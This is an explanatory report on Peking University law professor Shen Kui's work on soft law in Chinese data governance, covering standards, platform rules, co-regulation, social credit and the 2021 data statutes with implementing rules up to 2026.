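# Shen Kui on soft law in Chinese data governance

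## Soft law in Chinese legal thought and the state of data rules before 2020

Shen Kui (沈岿) is a professor at Peking University Law School who specialises in administrative law. According to ChinaFile's biography, last updated in July 2020, Shen researches soft law, risk governance and food safety, among other subjects, and is a past president of the Soft Law Society of the China Behavior Law Association. Early in 2020 Shen published "Data Governance and Soft Law", an article on the role of non-coercive rules in governing data. At that time China had no statute devoted to data security or personal information.

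Hard law means rules that the state can enforce through courts, penalties or other coercion. Soft law means rules meant to guide conduct in a community without that coercion, such as guidelines, codes of conduct, voluntary standards and the charters of trade associations. The term came from international law, where governments often sign declarations that no court can enforce. Wang Ruixue's *公共治理视野下的软法工具* (2020), an article on soft-law tools in public governance, credits Luo Haocai with establishing soft law in Chinese scholarship as a counterpart to hard law. Luo was a Peking University law professor and a former vice president of the Supreme People's Court. The word "soft" refers to how compliance is sought, and a soft rule may still strongly influence behaviour. *The Consultative Mechanism in China's Social Transformation* (2008), a speech published by the Tokyo Foundation, described soft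 law as "not legally binding" but able to produce practical effects.

### A disputed name

The idea of soft law met resistance because the standard Chinese definition of law excluded it. Luo Pengxing (2008), in *软法*, set out the definition that Marxist legal theory had made dominant: law expresses the will of the ruling class, the state makes or recognises it, and the state's coercive force guarantees it. Under that definition, an industry code of conduct is not law of any kind, even if companies follow it faithfully.

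Some defenders of soft law appeal to history. Ma Xiaohong (2017), in *“软法”定义*, argued that imperial China had two sets of rules. *Li*, usually translated as ritual, covered rank, family duty and ceremony, and people learned it mainly through teaching and example. *Fa* meant statutes and punishments. The Qin dynasty relied on *fa* and collapsed about sixteen years after unifying the country. From the Han onward, dynasties combined the two and gave *li* priority. Under the Qing, county officials gathered gentry and villagers each winter for a drinking ceremony at which known lawbreakers could not take a seat. The ceremony included speeches on loyalty and family duty and a reading of the statutes.

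Ma concluded that soft law has always been part of Chinese law, that it grows from below, and that it rests on social consensus. The history shows that rules without penalties ordered much of Chinese life, but it is weaker evidence that such rules work on their own. In one of Ma's examples, custom left loans to private agreement, but the Tang code had defaulting debtors beaten and ordered them to repay, so lenders and borrowers made their bargains knowing that a magistrate could step in.

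### Luo and Song's theory

In *Soft Law Is Law* (软法亦法, 2009), Luo Haocai and Song Gongde, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Governance, challenged the prevailing definition of law. According to HeinOnline's brochure for *Soft Law Governance*, the 2013 English edition, they were opposing the "state control" paradigm of law. The brochure also lists tables in which Luo and Song calculated the ratio of soft to hard norms in eight domains, including market oversight and public finance.

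Luo and Song's argument starts from a shift away from state administration, in which officials gave orders and citizens obeyed, to what they call public governance, in which companies, associations and residents' bodies carry out public tasks alongside the state. Most of these bodies have no police or courts, yet they make rules that people follow. Wang reports that Luo thought it unnecessary, impossible and unreasonable to run this whole field on coercive law, and called a mixture of hard and soft law China's basic model for solving public problems.

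The next step concerns why anyone obeys a rule. Shen's *论软法的实施机制* (2024), an article on how soft law comes to be put into practice, summarises Luo and Song's six answers. Applied to data, they look like this:

1. Habit, from following the crowd: a developer shows users a privacy notice because every other app does.
2. Agreement: an engineer collects less data because the engineer thinks that is right.
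3. Incentive: a company meets a voluntary standard to win a certificate that customers value.
4. Diffuse social pressure: a company drops a practice after bad press.
5. Pressure from an organisation: a member obeys its trade association's code for fear of expulsion.
6. Fear of state coercion: a company complies because a regulator can fine it.

Only the sixth is unique to hard law. The others can operate on soft law and also operate on hard law, since most people who obey a statute are not thinking about the penalty. Luo and Song inferred that state coercion distinguishes one class of law but cannot define law in general. They proposed a wider definition in which "public coercion" and self-discipline both count as ways of implementing law.

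The inference is sound within limits, but the fifth and sixth answers are hard to tell apart in practice. Wang, who supports the theory, concedes that people may well follow a soft rule because they expect harsher treatment if they do not. For example, a company that adopts a voluntary privacy standard the week before an inspection is responding to the inspector. Luo and Song also drew up their list to revise the definition of law. As Shen later observed, they offered few examples from practice and did not set out to explain how people come to follow a new soft rule.

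They sorted soft law into four classes, which Ma lists:

- provisions in statutes that guide, encourage or declare without imposing a penalty
- non-coercive norms issued by state organs
- the self-discipline rules of political organisations
- the self-governing rules of social communities, such as village compacts and association charters

Half of this list comes from the state, so it fits badly with Ma's picture of soft law as something that grows from below. The state's role is also a reason to avoid the rival label "folk law", which suggests custom and would leave out a ministry's guideline. Shen wrote about that choice of label in a 2016 piece, which Cheng (2021) cites in *Soft Law in the Prevention and Control of the COVID-19 Pandemic* as "Why Is It Soft Law Instead of Folk Law?".

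In a 2014 article cited by Wang, Shen used a theory of law as communication to justify the idea of soft law. Wang draws from it the point that sustained exchange and rational persuasion can lead people to observe a norm without the threat of severe sanctions. In Luo and Song's terms, this argument emphasises agreement. In a 2015 article, Shen applied soft law to risk communication, which means explaining hazards to the public. Wang refers to that article when describing how food regulators in several countries publish illustrated cases so that consumers can judge risks for themselves. Shen later became stricter about what counts as soft law, and *自治、国家强制与软法* (2023) re-examined autonomy and state coercion, the two tests that mainstream theory used to define the category.

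In a passage that Wang quotes, Luo warned that soft law, like any other law, can become bad law, and that it must remain subordinate to the constitution, respect basic rights and leave to statute the matters that only statute may decide. Wang adds that officials can use informal measures to avoid the procedures that formal ones require. Cheng found that COVID-19 guidance was easier to adopt, and so more useful, because it was not binding, but also found problems with legality and public participation. Cheng's references include a February 2020 news report of a minor whom the authorities punished after the minor refused to wear a mask and cooperate, and a commentary on the legal ground for detaining people over masks.

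### Standards, platform rules and shared regulation

Much of the soft law relevant to data consists of technical standards. China's Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, recognises several kinds, which differ in who issues them and how binding they are.

| Kind of standard | Issued by | Force | Data example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The state | Organisations must comply | GB 17859 (1999), which sets five levels of security protection for computer information systems |
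| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The state | Voluntary, unless a law, contract or regulator makes it count | GB/T 35273 (2017), the Personal Information Security Specification |
| Group standard | An industry association or alliance | For members by agreement, or for anyone who chooses it | A 2020 standard from the Telecommunication Terminal Industry Forum Association for judging whether apps collect only the personal information they need |
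| Enterprise standard | A single company | Internal, but the company's products and services must meet any standard it has publicly declared | A cloud provider's own standard for encrypting and deleting customers' files |

Ministries and local governments issue recommended standards too. A mandatory standard is hard law in technical form. A recommended national standard is harder to classify, because the state writes it but leaves compliance voluntary. Li Jialun and Zhang Xiaomeng (2026), in *Regulation of Power in Audit Standards*, studied a recent example, GB/T 45263, a 2025 guide to how sharing-economy platforms should vet the people who offer goods or services through them. Statutes set the minimum requirements, and the standard adds the detailed steps. Li and Zhang found that this arrangement was easier for companies to apply, but that it enlarged the platforms' power to interpret the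 rules, that the drafting was not transparent enough, and that the public had no effective means of supervision.

Platform rules are the terms, policies and sanctions that an online platform applies to its users, merchants and app developers. An app store that removes an app for secretly copying users' contact lists is enforcing a platform rule about data. In *网络平台的公共性及其实现*, Liu Quan treats this as private power, exercised above all over merchants. Liu accepts that it can make up for the limits of government regulation, but argues that platforms should meet basic standards of procedural and substantive fairness and that courts should review abuses. Following soft law is therefore not always a free choice, since a merchant whose whole trade runs through one platform can hardly refuse its rules.

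In self-regulation, companies or industry bodies make their own rules and supervise their own compliance. In the Internet Society of China's 2002 pledge, for example, signatories promised to keep users' information confidential. (Shen also applies the term to government agencies in *Administrative “Self-Regulation” and the Rule of Administrative Law in China*.) In co-regulation, the state sets goals or a legal framework, and private bodies write or apply the detailed rules under its supervision. In March 2019, for example, two national regulators launched a voluntary security certificate for apps that assessed them against the Personal Information Security Specification. The regulators encouraged app stores and search engines to label certified apps and recommend them first.

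All these kinds of soft rules can also serve as drafts for hard ones. In *互聯網金融軟法治理的思考*, Huang Zhen recommended that internet finance companies first develop their own rules, that these be distilled into industry standards and association codes, and that regulators study the result before turning it into law. Something similar had already happened in consumer law. Dai Xin's *重新发现社会规范* (2019), a study of social norms in Chinese internet law, reports that some platforms let customers return online purchases within seven days without giving a reason before the legislature wrote that right into the consumer protection statute.

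### The binding rules in early 2020

Data did not follow that pattern. Dai writes that for the first twenty years of its internet industry, China had no data protection law and almost no industry or popular norms on how companies should collect and handle users' data. Lawmakers put a personal information statute on their agenda in the early 2000s, then repeatedly shelved it. Dai suggests that public bodies' own long-standing collection of personal information held back the growth of a privacy norm among the public, and names the lack of both law and norms as an important cause of the large black market in personal data. This suggests that soft law does not always appear where hard law is missing, since companies that profited from loose handling of data had little reason to write rules against it.

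China's hard law on data developed piecemeal. A 2012 decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, set the first high-level rules on personal information online. The legislature added provisions on personal information to the consumer protection statute in 2013 and to the Criminal Law in 2015. The fourth chapter of the Cybersecurity Law, in force from June 2017, contained what Dai considered the first fairly complete set of basic data privacy principles.

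As the law stood in early 2020, Article 41 required network operators, a term that covers almost anyone running an online service, to collect and use personal information only in lawful, proper and necessary ways. They had to publish their rules, state the purpose, method and scope of collection, and obtain consent. Article 42 barred them from passing personal information to others without consent, unless they had processed it so that nobody could identify the person or reverse the processing. It also required them to keep the information secure and report leaks to users and the authorities. Article 43 let people have errors corrected, and have their information deleted if an operator had broken the law or its agreement with them. Regulators could fine an offending operator up to ten times its illegal gains, or up to one million yuan if it had made none.

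Two other articles covered more than personal information. Article 21 required operators to classify their data and to back up and encrypt important data. Article 37 required operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment systems, to store in mainland China the personal information and important data they gathered there. If they needed to send it abroad for business, they first had to pass a security assessment.

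The statute also provided for softer rules. Article 11 called on industry organisations to strengthen self-discipline and draw up codes of conduct for their members, and Article 15 supported companies, universities and industry bodies in helping to write national and industry standards.

The law left large gaps for companies trying to comply. It did not define "important data", although two of its main duties depended on the term. It gave no test for what was necessary, so a torch app could argue that it needed access to a phone's contacts. It did not say whether a pre-ticked box counted as consent, and it had no separate category for sensitive information such as health records or fingerprints. The General Provisions of the Civil Law, in force from October 2017, left the protection of data as property to whatever other statutes might provide.

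The Personal Information Security Specification defined sensitive personal information, called for explicit consent before an organisation collected it, and included a model privacy policy. But it was a recommended standard, so a company did not break the law by ignoring it.

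## The 2020 article: the case for combining hard and soft law

Shen's "Data Governance and Soft Law" appeared in the first 2020 issue of *Caijing Faxue*, the law journal of the Central University of Finance and Economics. The article's text was not available for this report, so this section reconstructs the case for combining hard and soft law from other sources. The views credited to Shen come from Shen's article on the social credit system, *社会信用体系建设的法治之道* (2019), published a few months earlier. The rest of the argument comes from other scholars.

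Social credit is a government-led programme that records whether people and organisations keep their promises and obey the law, then rewards or penalises them. Shen analysed it under the principles of public law and did not treat its rules as a branch of soft law. The programme is still closely related to data governance, because it relies on records that agencies collect and share, and most of its penalties are based on documents that rank below statutes.

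### Why statutes need help

Data governance includes deciding who may collect, hold, share or sell data, or send it abroad. Cai Cuihong and Wang Yuanzhi (2020), in *全球数据治理*, describe states disagreeing over the ownership of data and its movement across borders, and an imbalance between the interests of individuals, companies and governments. Chen Bing and Gu Dandan (2020), in *数字经济下数据共享理路的反思与再造*, focus more on sharing and want consent rules to vary with who uses the data, what they do with it and in what setting.

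The term can also mean using data to govern. For example, Chinese courts publish lists of people who have not obeyed judgments, and airlines and railways then refuse to carry those people. According to news reports that Shen cites, by February 2019 airlines had blocked 19.41 million attempts to fly and railways had blocked 5.61 million attempts to take a train. The same reports say that 3.66 million defaulters had complied under the pressure.

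Legislation works poorly in this field partly because the field changes so fast. Liu Quan (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑*, argues that command-and-control regulation can easily stifle a digital economy whose development is deeply uncertain. A State Council regulation in force from 1 January 2020 required officials to apply "inclusive and prudent" oversight to new technologies and business models. Liu takes this to mean giving a new business time and room for error, and intervening according to the size of the public risk. Liu admits that such flexibility makes regulation less predictable.

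In *信息社会中的技术反噬效应及其法治挑战*, a study of four online controversies, Lu Yufeng argues that filling gaps in statutes will not stop internet companies from misusing information technology. Power has dispersed again, governments may lack the motive to regulate, and officials struggle to show that a particular intervention is reasonable. Lu proposes that the law intervene indirectly, by pushing the information society to examine and correct itself.

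Soft law can help with the first problem by supplying detail that a drafting committee can revise without waiting for the legislature. It can also give regulators options short of punishment. Wang Ruixue borrows the "enforcement pyramid" from Western regulatory theory, with persuasion and warning letters at the base and the loss of a licence at the top. Regulators should do most of their work near the base. Wang insists that soft tools have their own value even when hard ones are also available, and distinguishes them from appeals to morality or sentiment because soft law still works through rules.

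Shen's article on social credit is most useful on how far soft rules may go, which none of the above shows. Shen sorts the social credit system's penalties into six kinds. The right-hand column below applies them to an app developer as an illustration.

| Measure | What it involves in social credit | Possible equivalent for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The agency keeps the misconduct on file | A regulator logs a breach |
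| Reminder | The agency warns the person or calls them in for a talk | Officials summon the developer |
| Closer supervision | More inspections, and heavier penalties for a repeat | More frequent testing of the app |
| Damage to reputation | Publication, public criticism or loss of honours | A regulator names the app in public |
| Loss of eligibility | Exclusion from public resources, posts or professions | A ban on offering apps |
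| Restriction of liberty | Bans on flying, leaving the country or buying property | A flight ban on the developer's manager |

Shen holds that the last three reduce people's rights or interests, so an agency needs a basis in a statute, regulation or formal administrative rule before it uses them. The agency cannot avoid this requirement by ordering an association or a company to impose the measure. In Shen's view, Jiangsu province broke this principle with a 2013 document that barred people with serious marks against them from applying for civil service jobs. The Civil Servant Law had already listed who was ineligible and allowed only statutes to add to the list.

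A penalty needs a legal basis, but that alone does not justify it. Shen expected future legislation to authorise many of these penalties, and therefore also tested them against other principles. Some local governments punished young men who refused military service by restricting their access to loans, business registration and housing support. Shen found no proper connection between the offence and these penalties, and thought them excessive because the Military Service Law and the Criminal Law already punished refusal to serve. Penalties for the same conduct also varied by place. A district in Guizhou extended the loss of hardship aid to one man's family, while a county in Hainan imposed no such penalty.

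Applied to data, Shen's principles leave fines, bans and the public naming of offenders to hard law. Soft law can explain how to meet a legal duty or encourage companies to do more than the duty requires. But a rule that begins as an explanation can become the basis for deciding who gets punished.

### Industry standards

In October 2020, a photo-editing app might ask for the user's contacts as soon as it opens, and its developer might say this is to help users find friends. (This example is not Shen's.) Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law requires consent and a necessary purpose. A set of 2016 provisions from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, is more specific. Under these provisions, an app may not read contacts without telling the user and obtaining consent, and may not switch on functions unrelated to its service. But the developer can reply that finding friends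 is part of the service.

The Personal Information Security Specification (GB/T 35273) deals with that reply. Its revised edition came out in March 2020 and took effect that October. It lists contacts among sensitive personal information, so the app needs explicit consent, such as a deliberate tap on "agree" after a clear explanation. Under the standard, the app should ask when someone opens the friend finder. The developer may collect only the types of information that a function needs to work, and must keep functions separate so that a user who declines to look for friends can still edit photos.

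A national technical committee on information security, known as TC260, manages the standard. The organisations that drafted the 2017 edition included universities, state institutes, Alibaba and Tencent. Companies follow the standard partly because it saves them from guessing what "necessary" means, and partly because the 2019 app certificate depends on it.

The presence of Alibaba and Tencent raises the objection that companies will write rules to suit themselves, and one part of the Specification gives this some support. The Cybersecurity Law required consent and made no exception for contracts, but the 2017 Specification exempted information necessary to perform a contract the user had asked for or to keep the product running safely. A company could try to avoid asking for consent by writing data collection into its terms and calling them a contract. The 2020 edition kept the exception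 but added a note that a privacy policy should not count as such a contract.

The drafters closed the loophole within three years, which is quick compared with Chinese data legislation, but they had created it themselves, and it favoured companies. A recommended standard cannot excuse a breach of statute, though a regulator that uses the standard as its checklist may never bring a case over the breach.

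Shen's work on credit scoring also raises a doubt about the people who apply a standard. In Suining, a county in Jiangsu, residents could earn points by visiting a welfare home. The scoring rule looked neutral but favoured civil servants. Among those who received points, they outnumbered ordinary people by twenty to one, because ordinary people had fewer ways to earn them.

Shen also discusses Jiangsu Tianjiayi Chemical, which in 2014 was in the first group of companies to pass the province's assessment against a credit management standard. Local environmental officials penalised it six times between 2016 and 2018, and in February 2018 the national work safety regulator listed thirteen hazards at its plant. The plant exploded in March 2019 and killed at least 78 people. Shen used the case to argue that a credit rating will not deter powerful companies that local governments indulge. An assessment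 against a privacy standard has the same weakness if the assessor depends on the company's money or on a government that wants the company to succeed.

### Platform rules

The photo app also has a privacy policy, which the developer writes alone. This seemingly soft rule can have legal force because Article 41 also requires operators to handle information according to their agreements with users. If the developer states in the policy that contacts never leave the phone but then uploads them, it can be in breach of the statute.

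The arrangement relies on users to notice and complain. Feng Guo and Yan Haoyu (2024), in *数据受托人信义义务的理论阐释与制度进路*, argue that people have limited ability to exercise their data rights and that the remedies work poorly. They would give the companies that hold the data fiduciary duties like a trustee's, so that users would not have to deal with constant requests.

Contact lists pose an extra problem because most of the information in them is about people who have never opened the app. In July 2020, the Beijing Internet Court ruled against the video app Douyin in a case brought by a user whose name and phone number it had obtained from other people's contact lists. A better privacy policy would not have helped, because the user had not yet signed up when Douyin collected the details.

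App stores have more leverage over the developer because they can remove the app. Apple's review guidelines, for instance, forbid developers from using people's contacts to build their own contact database. The 2016 provisions also required stores operating in China to supervise the apps they carried and to warn, suspend or remove those that broke the rules. A store that removes the photo app may therefore be protecting its own reputation, carrying out a public duty, or both.

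Wang Ruixue warns against assuming that a private body's measures respect people's choices just because state force does not back them. Platforms gain power over others by holding and processing large amounts of information, and they can threaten individual rights in ways that are hard to see. Wang therefore asks both companies and officials to take special care with sanctions that damage a person's reputation or eligibility.

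In Shen's account of social credit, companies have commercial reasons to join public schemes. Technology companies can sell their systems to local governments, obtain subsidies and lobby for more support. Shen also describes an agreement among eight internet companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and Didi, to share information about fake transactions and inflated ratings. This can protect customers, but a small merchant wrongly accused by one platform could then have trouble with all eight.

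A lawsuit that Chen and Gu list among the main disputes over data shows how private interest and public benefit can coincide. Maimai, a professional networking app, matched phone contacts its users uploaded with profiles on Sina's microblogging service, Weibo, and displayed information about people who had never joined Maimai. Weibo's agreement with developers required them to obtain users' consent, and in 2016 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court relied partly on that agreement when it found that Maimai had competed unfairly. The consent requirement protected Weibo's users and its control of a valuable collection of data.

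The self-interest objection matters where the user's interest and the platform's diverge, but it does not show that platform rules are bad. An app store has every reason to remove a small photo app that copies contacts, but much less reason to remove its own messaging app for doing the same. A purely voluntary system cannot make the store remove its own app, which is a strong reason to keep a statutory duty that binds the platform too.

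### Co-regulation

In January 2019, four national agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, began a campaign against apps that collected personal information illegally. TC260, the committee responsible for the voluntary standard, joined the China Consumers Association and two internet industry bodies in a working group to assess whether apps complied with the law.

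Late in 2019 the four agencies issued a method for identifying violations, which regulators could consult and companies could use to check their own apps. Under this method, an app breaches the necessity principle if it withholds its functions because a user declines an unnecessary permission. The industry ministry also began publicly naming apps whose developers had not fixed problems after a warning. If the photo app closes whenever a user denies it access to their contacts, it now faces a real risk of being publicly named and removed.

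By this stage a sensible developer would have treated the Specification as compulsory, even though it was a voluntary standard. It informed the assessments, and the agencies' method for deciding whether a company had broken the Cybersecurity Law used similar tests.

Shen had described this kind of change in the social credit system. Formally, the government only encouraged companies and social organisations to take part. But many Chinese companies belong to the state and many social organisations are attached to it, so encouragement, Shen wrote, easily becomes a requirement in practice. By January 2019 the All-China Federation of Trade Unions had signed 19 memoranda on joint punishment and the Communist Youth League had signed 18. The company that ran the national market for small companies' shares adopted punishments expressly to carry out a State Council opinion.

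A critic can therefore say that the Specification had become binding law without passing through a legislature. Shen's principle of lawful administration provides the legal grounds for this objection, since it bars an agency from adding to people's duties, directly or through someone else, without a basis in law. Publishing drafts for comment, as TC260 did during the revision, improves a standard but does not supply that basis.

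The seriousness of the objection depends on how the regulator uses the standard. If the regulator treats the Specification as evidence of what "necessary" means in Article 41, and lets a developer show that its own practice meets the statute in another way, the duty still comes from the statute. If the regulator punishes any departure from the Specification, the standard has become the rule, and the objection succeeds. The Cybersecurity Law provides for publicising violations of the law, but not failures to follow a recommended standard, so an agency that names the photo app should be able to point to a breach of Article 41.

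A small developer facing removal next week will fix the app rather than argue about the source of the duty, so courts may have few chances to draw the line. A company that sues over an administrative penalty can ask the court to examine the agency document behind it, which would cover the 2019 method. It is less clear whether the company could challenge a recommended standard this way.

Scholars of soft law in neighbouring fields have found the same problem. Yao Ruonan (2024), in *个人信息跨境保护的国际软法之治与中国路径*, finds that international soft law on personal information fills gaps in the rules, but that its application is uncertain and its transparency doubtful. Yao recommends fair procedure and wider participation in rule-making. Wang Lan, in *全球數字金融監管異化的軟法治理歸正*, recommends that soft law on global digital finance contain some hard elements, including duties, procedural safeguards and graded enforcement.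 These would make up for weak participation and stop members from following only the rules that suit them. But each hard element makes the arrangement less voluntary, and so strengthens its members' claim to proper legislative procedure.

Wang Ruixue offers conditions that regulators could apply without changing the law. Officials must have a legitimate aim, which means serving the public and not shifting responsibility or saving themselves work. They must gather only the information they need, and respect the choices and dignity of the people it describes. Wang adds that close monitoring regulates behaviour even if no penalty follows. Officials must also choose a suitable tool, preferring a single mild measure to a set of open-ended sanctions from several departments.

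The app campaign did fairly well on the last condition, at least where the ministry warned developers and gave them time before naming them. The certificate is harder to defend. Wang points out that missing a reward can feel much like a punishment. A developer that obeyed Article 41 but could not afford the assessment might rank below certified apps in the search results.

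## The 2021 data laws: what became binding and what stayed soft

Shen's article appeared in early 2020, before China had either of its two main data statutes. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted the Data Security Law on 10 June 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August. The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, covers data of all kinds and puts national security first. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, covers information about identifiable people.

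Both statutes combine binding duties with voluntary codes and standards. This fits the case for mixing hard and soft law, but it does not show that Shen influenced the drafting, and no known document ties Shen's 2020 article to either law. According to NPC Observer's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, a record of the statute's passage, the legislature had the law on its annual plan by 2019, and the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission was the principal drafter. The law's provision on industry codes also closely resembles one in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017. Other scholars' efforts to inform the legislation are better documented. In *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)*, Zhang and Ge (2019) wrote their own version of the statute as a reference for lawmakers, a year before the first official draft came out.

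The provisions that matter most for soft law fall into three groups. Some turn good practice into a duty. Others encourage associations, companies and standards bodies to write rules, without penalising those that decline. The rest leave a rule voluntary but attach a legal benefit or risk to following it.

| Treatment of soft rules | Data Security Law | Personal Information Protection Law |
|---|---|---|
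| Turned into duties | Articles 29 and 30: monitoring risks, and assessing them regularly for important data | Articles 16, 29, 54 and 58: no refusal of service for withholding unnecessary information, separate consent for sensitive information, audits, and platform rules |
| Encouraged | Articles 9, 10, 17 and 18: shared governance, industry codes, standards and certification | Articles 11 and 62: shared governance, specialised standards and certification services |
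| Given legal consequences | Article 27: security duties tied to a national grading system | Articles 38 and 69: routes for sending information abroad, and proof of fault |

### Good practice that became a duty

Before 2021, the voluntary Personal Information Security Specification included a category of sensitive personal information and advised companies to obtain explicit consent for it. The Personal Information Protection Law now contains both ideas. Article 28, in the *Translation* (2021) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project, defines sensitive information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. Article 29 requires separate consent, so a company cannot include the request in a general agreement. Articles 54 and 55 require the audits and impact assessments that the Specification had only recommended.

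These duties may not have come from the Specification. Su and Zhang (2025) note in *Adaptive Sovereignty* that scholars widely see the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as an inspiration for China's data laws, and the European regulation has similar rules. The change in penalties is clearer. The Specification had none, but under Article 66 of the statute, a company that breaches the law and refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of up to one million yuan. In grave cases the limit is 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue.

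Lawmakers also adopted a rule that favoured companies. Article 13 wrote into law the Specification's exception to consent for information needed to perform a contract. This made a legally doubtful practice lawful, provided the information really is necessary for the contract.

Article 58 deals with platforms. It applies to companies that run important internet platforms with many users and complex business models. These companies must:

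- set up a compliance system and an independent supervisory body whose members come mainly from outside the company
- write platform rules that are open, fair and just, and that tell merchants and developers how to handle personal information
- stop serving merchants and developers that seriously break the law
- publish regular reports on how they protect personal information

The law now requires a large platform to have privacy rules for the businesses it hosts, but the platform still writes them, which makes this co-regulation with a statutory basis. The outside body could also press an app store to discipline its apps.

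The main change for the photo-editing app that asks for users' contacts is Article 16, which bars a developer from refusing service because a user withholds consent, unless the information is necessary for the service. The four agencies' 2019 method for identifying violations already contained a similar test, and the statute gave it a firmer basis. The developer can still argue that a friend finder needs the whole contact list. Article 28 does not include contacts in its examples of sensitive information, although the Specification does, so a regulator that wanted to require separate consent for contacts would have to rely on the article's general definition.

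### Codes and standards that lawmakers encouraged

Article 9 of the Data Security Law promotes joint participation by government departments, industry bodies, research institutions, companies and individuals. Article 11 of the Personal Information Protection Law has similar wording. Neither gives members of the public a right to sit on a drafting committee or to have their comments answered.

Article 10 of the Data Security Law appears to impose a duty on industry associations. In the official English text, the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), they "shall" write codes of conduct and standards, strengthen self-regulation and guide their members. DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) of the same law has "are to", and specifies group standards. But the main penalty clause, Article 45, covers breaches of Articles 27, 29 and 30, so an association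 that never writes a code faces no fine under it. The State Council later chose milder wording in Article 7 of the Network Data Security Management Regulations, under which the state "supports" associations in writing such codes.

Article 17 puts government departments in charge of organising data security standards and provides for support to companies, social groups and universities that take part. This keeps the arrangement that produced the Specification, in which officials were in charge and large companies were among the drafters. The article contains no rule on how to balance companies' interests against those of users. Article 18 encourages testing and certification services.

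Article 62 of the Personal Information Protection Law makes the Cyberspace Administration of China responsible for coordinating specialised rules and standards for small organisations, facial recognition and artificial intelligence. For small organisations, regulators chose binding rules. The financial news outlet Yicai (2026) reported that these took effect on 1 September 2026 and apply to anyone handling the personal information of fewer than 100,000 people. The rules simplify notices, consent and audits, include self-assessment forms for small companies, and set out when regulators should reduce or waive penalties. Xinhua reported that they also support companies and social organisations in offering small organisations training and advice.

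The photo app could lose this relief because of the contacts it collects. If 2,000 users each uploaded the details of 100 different people, the developer would hold information on about 200,000 people.

### Voluntary rules with legal consequences

Under Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law, a company can send personal information abroad if it passes a government security assessment, obtains certification from a specialised body, signs a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or meets another condition set by law or by the Cyberspace Administration. Certification is voluntary, but a company with no other lawful route needs it to send the information abroad.

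The standard contract looks like a private agreement, but the regulator writes its terms and companies must notify the regulator after signing. Su and Zhang cite critics who think the notification requirement undermines voluntary adoption. Su and Zhang also report that few firms have used certification and that many prefer the stricter security assessment, because official approval gives them clearer proof of compliance. This counts against the assumption that companies will choose flexible rules when they can, since a company facing a large fine may value certainty more.

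Article 27 of China's Data Security Law gives force to security standards. It requires companies that handle data over the internet to meet their security duties on the basis of the Multi-Level Protection System, under which organisations grade their computer systems by risk and protect them accordingly. The baseline requirements are in GB/T 22239, a recommended national standard, but a company that treats it as optional risks breaching Article 27. A breach can bring a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and up to two million if the company refuses to correct it or causes a serious leak.

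New rules on risk assessment refer to standards more directly. According to Huanqiu's report on the measures, organisations that handle important data must assess their risks every year from 20 August 2026, while regulators encourage others to do so at least every three years. Assessors must follow the law and "refer to" (*canzhao*) the relevant national standards. This wording gives assessors more discretion than an order to comply, but one who departs from a standard will probably have to explain why.

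A standard can affect whether the Personal Information Protection Law applies. The statute excludes anonymised information, which it defines as information that cannot identify anyone and cannot be restored, but it contains no technical test for this. JD Supra's *China Monthly Data Protection Update* (2025) reports that TC260, the standards committee, released draft guides in November 2025 on identifying, de-identifying and anonymising personal information. Following such a guide does not guarantee that a court will agree that a company's data is anonymous, but it gives the company a better argument if someone sues, because under Article 69 a company whose handling of personal information causes harm is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

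Under the rules for small organisations, a certified organisation may now skip compliance audits while its certificate is valid. Voluntary certification can thus replace a statutory duty, though it saves money only if it costs less than the audits.

### Implementing rules up to 2026

Regulators have filled in much of the detail through regulations and departmental rules, which bind companies but rank below statutes.

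| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| Network Data Security Management Regulations | In force since 1 January 2025 | Detailed duties under the three main data statutes |
| Measures on compliance audits | In force since 1 May 2025 | An audit at least every two years for anyone handling the information of more than 10 million people |
| Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law | Adopted 28 October 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | Higher fines and a new article on artificial intelligence |
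| Measures on online trading platform rules | In force since 1 February 2026 | Duties of openness and fairness when platforms write and apply rules |
| Measures on network data risk assessment | In force since 20 August 2026 | Yearly assessments for important data |
| Provisions on small personal information handlers | In force since 1 September 2026 | Simpler duties and lighter penalties |
| Provisions on apps' collection of personal information | Draft published 10 January 2026 | Specific rules for apps |
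| Provisions on large personal information handlers | Draft published 7 August 2026, comments closed 7 September | Official designation, oversight committees and storage in China |

The amended Cybersecurity Law contains both hard and soft elements. The translation of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025) describes the new language on state support for artificial intelligence (AI) as the most notable change. The new article also calls for better ethical norms for AI, which would be soft law.

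The changes to platform rules go further. Under the measures on online trading platforms, platforms must follow principles of openness, fairness and justice when they write, change or apply service agreements, rules for merchants, dispute procedures or privacy rules. Liu Quan had argued for fairness standards of this kind. The measures do not cover terms that a platform negotiates separately with one business.

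The draft on large handlers combines two drafts from 2025 and details the duties in Article 58. Caixin's *China Proposes Independent Privacy Oversight Committees for Big Tech* (2026) calls it a further step in implementing the law's "gatekeeper" provision. To designate companies, officials would consider whether a company handles the information of at least 10 million people, how important or varied its services are, and how far its activities could affect national security, the economy or the public.

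Each designated company would need an oversight committee. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the committee would have at least seven members, at least two-thirds of them from outside the company, and an outsider would be chair. China Briefing, a business advisory publication, adds that the committee would supervise how the company writes and revises its platform rules. The company would choose and pay the members, which could make them reluctant to criticise it. The draft partly addresses this by requiring outside members to be independent. It also lets the company's head of personal information protection go directly to the provincial regulator if managers ignore a compliance warning without good reason.

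Article 58 had been in force for almost five years when this draft came out. During that time, large platforms had a statutory duty to set up an outside body, but no final national rules specified who should sit on it or what it should do. Without such rules, a statutory duty can leave a company nearly as much discretion as a voluntary code.

### Whether hard law has gained ground

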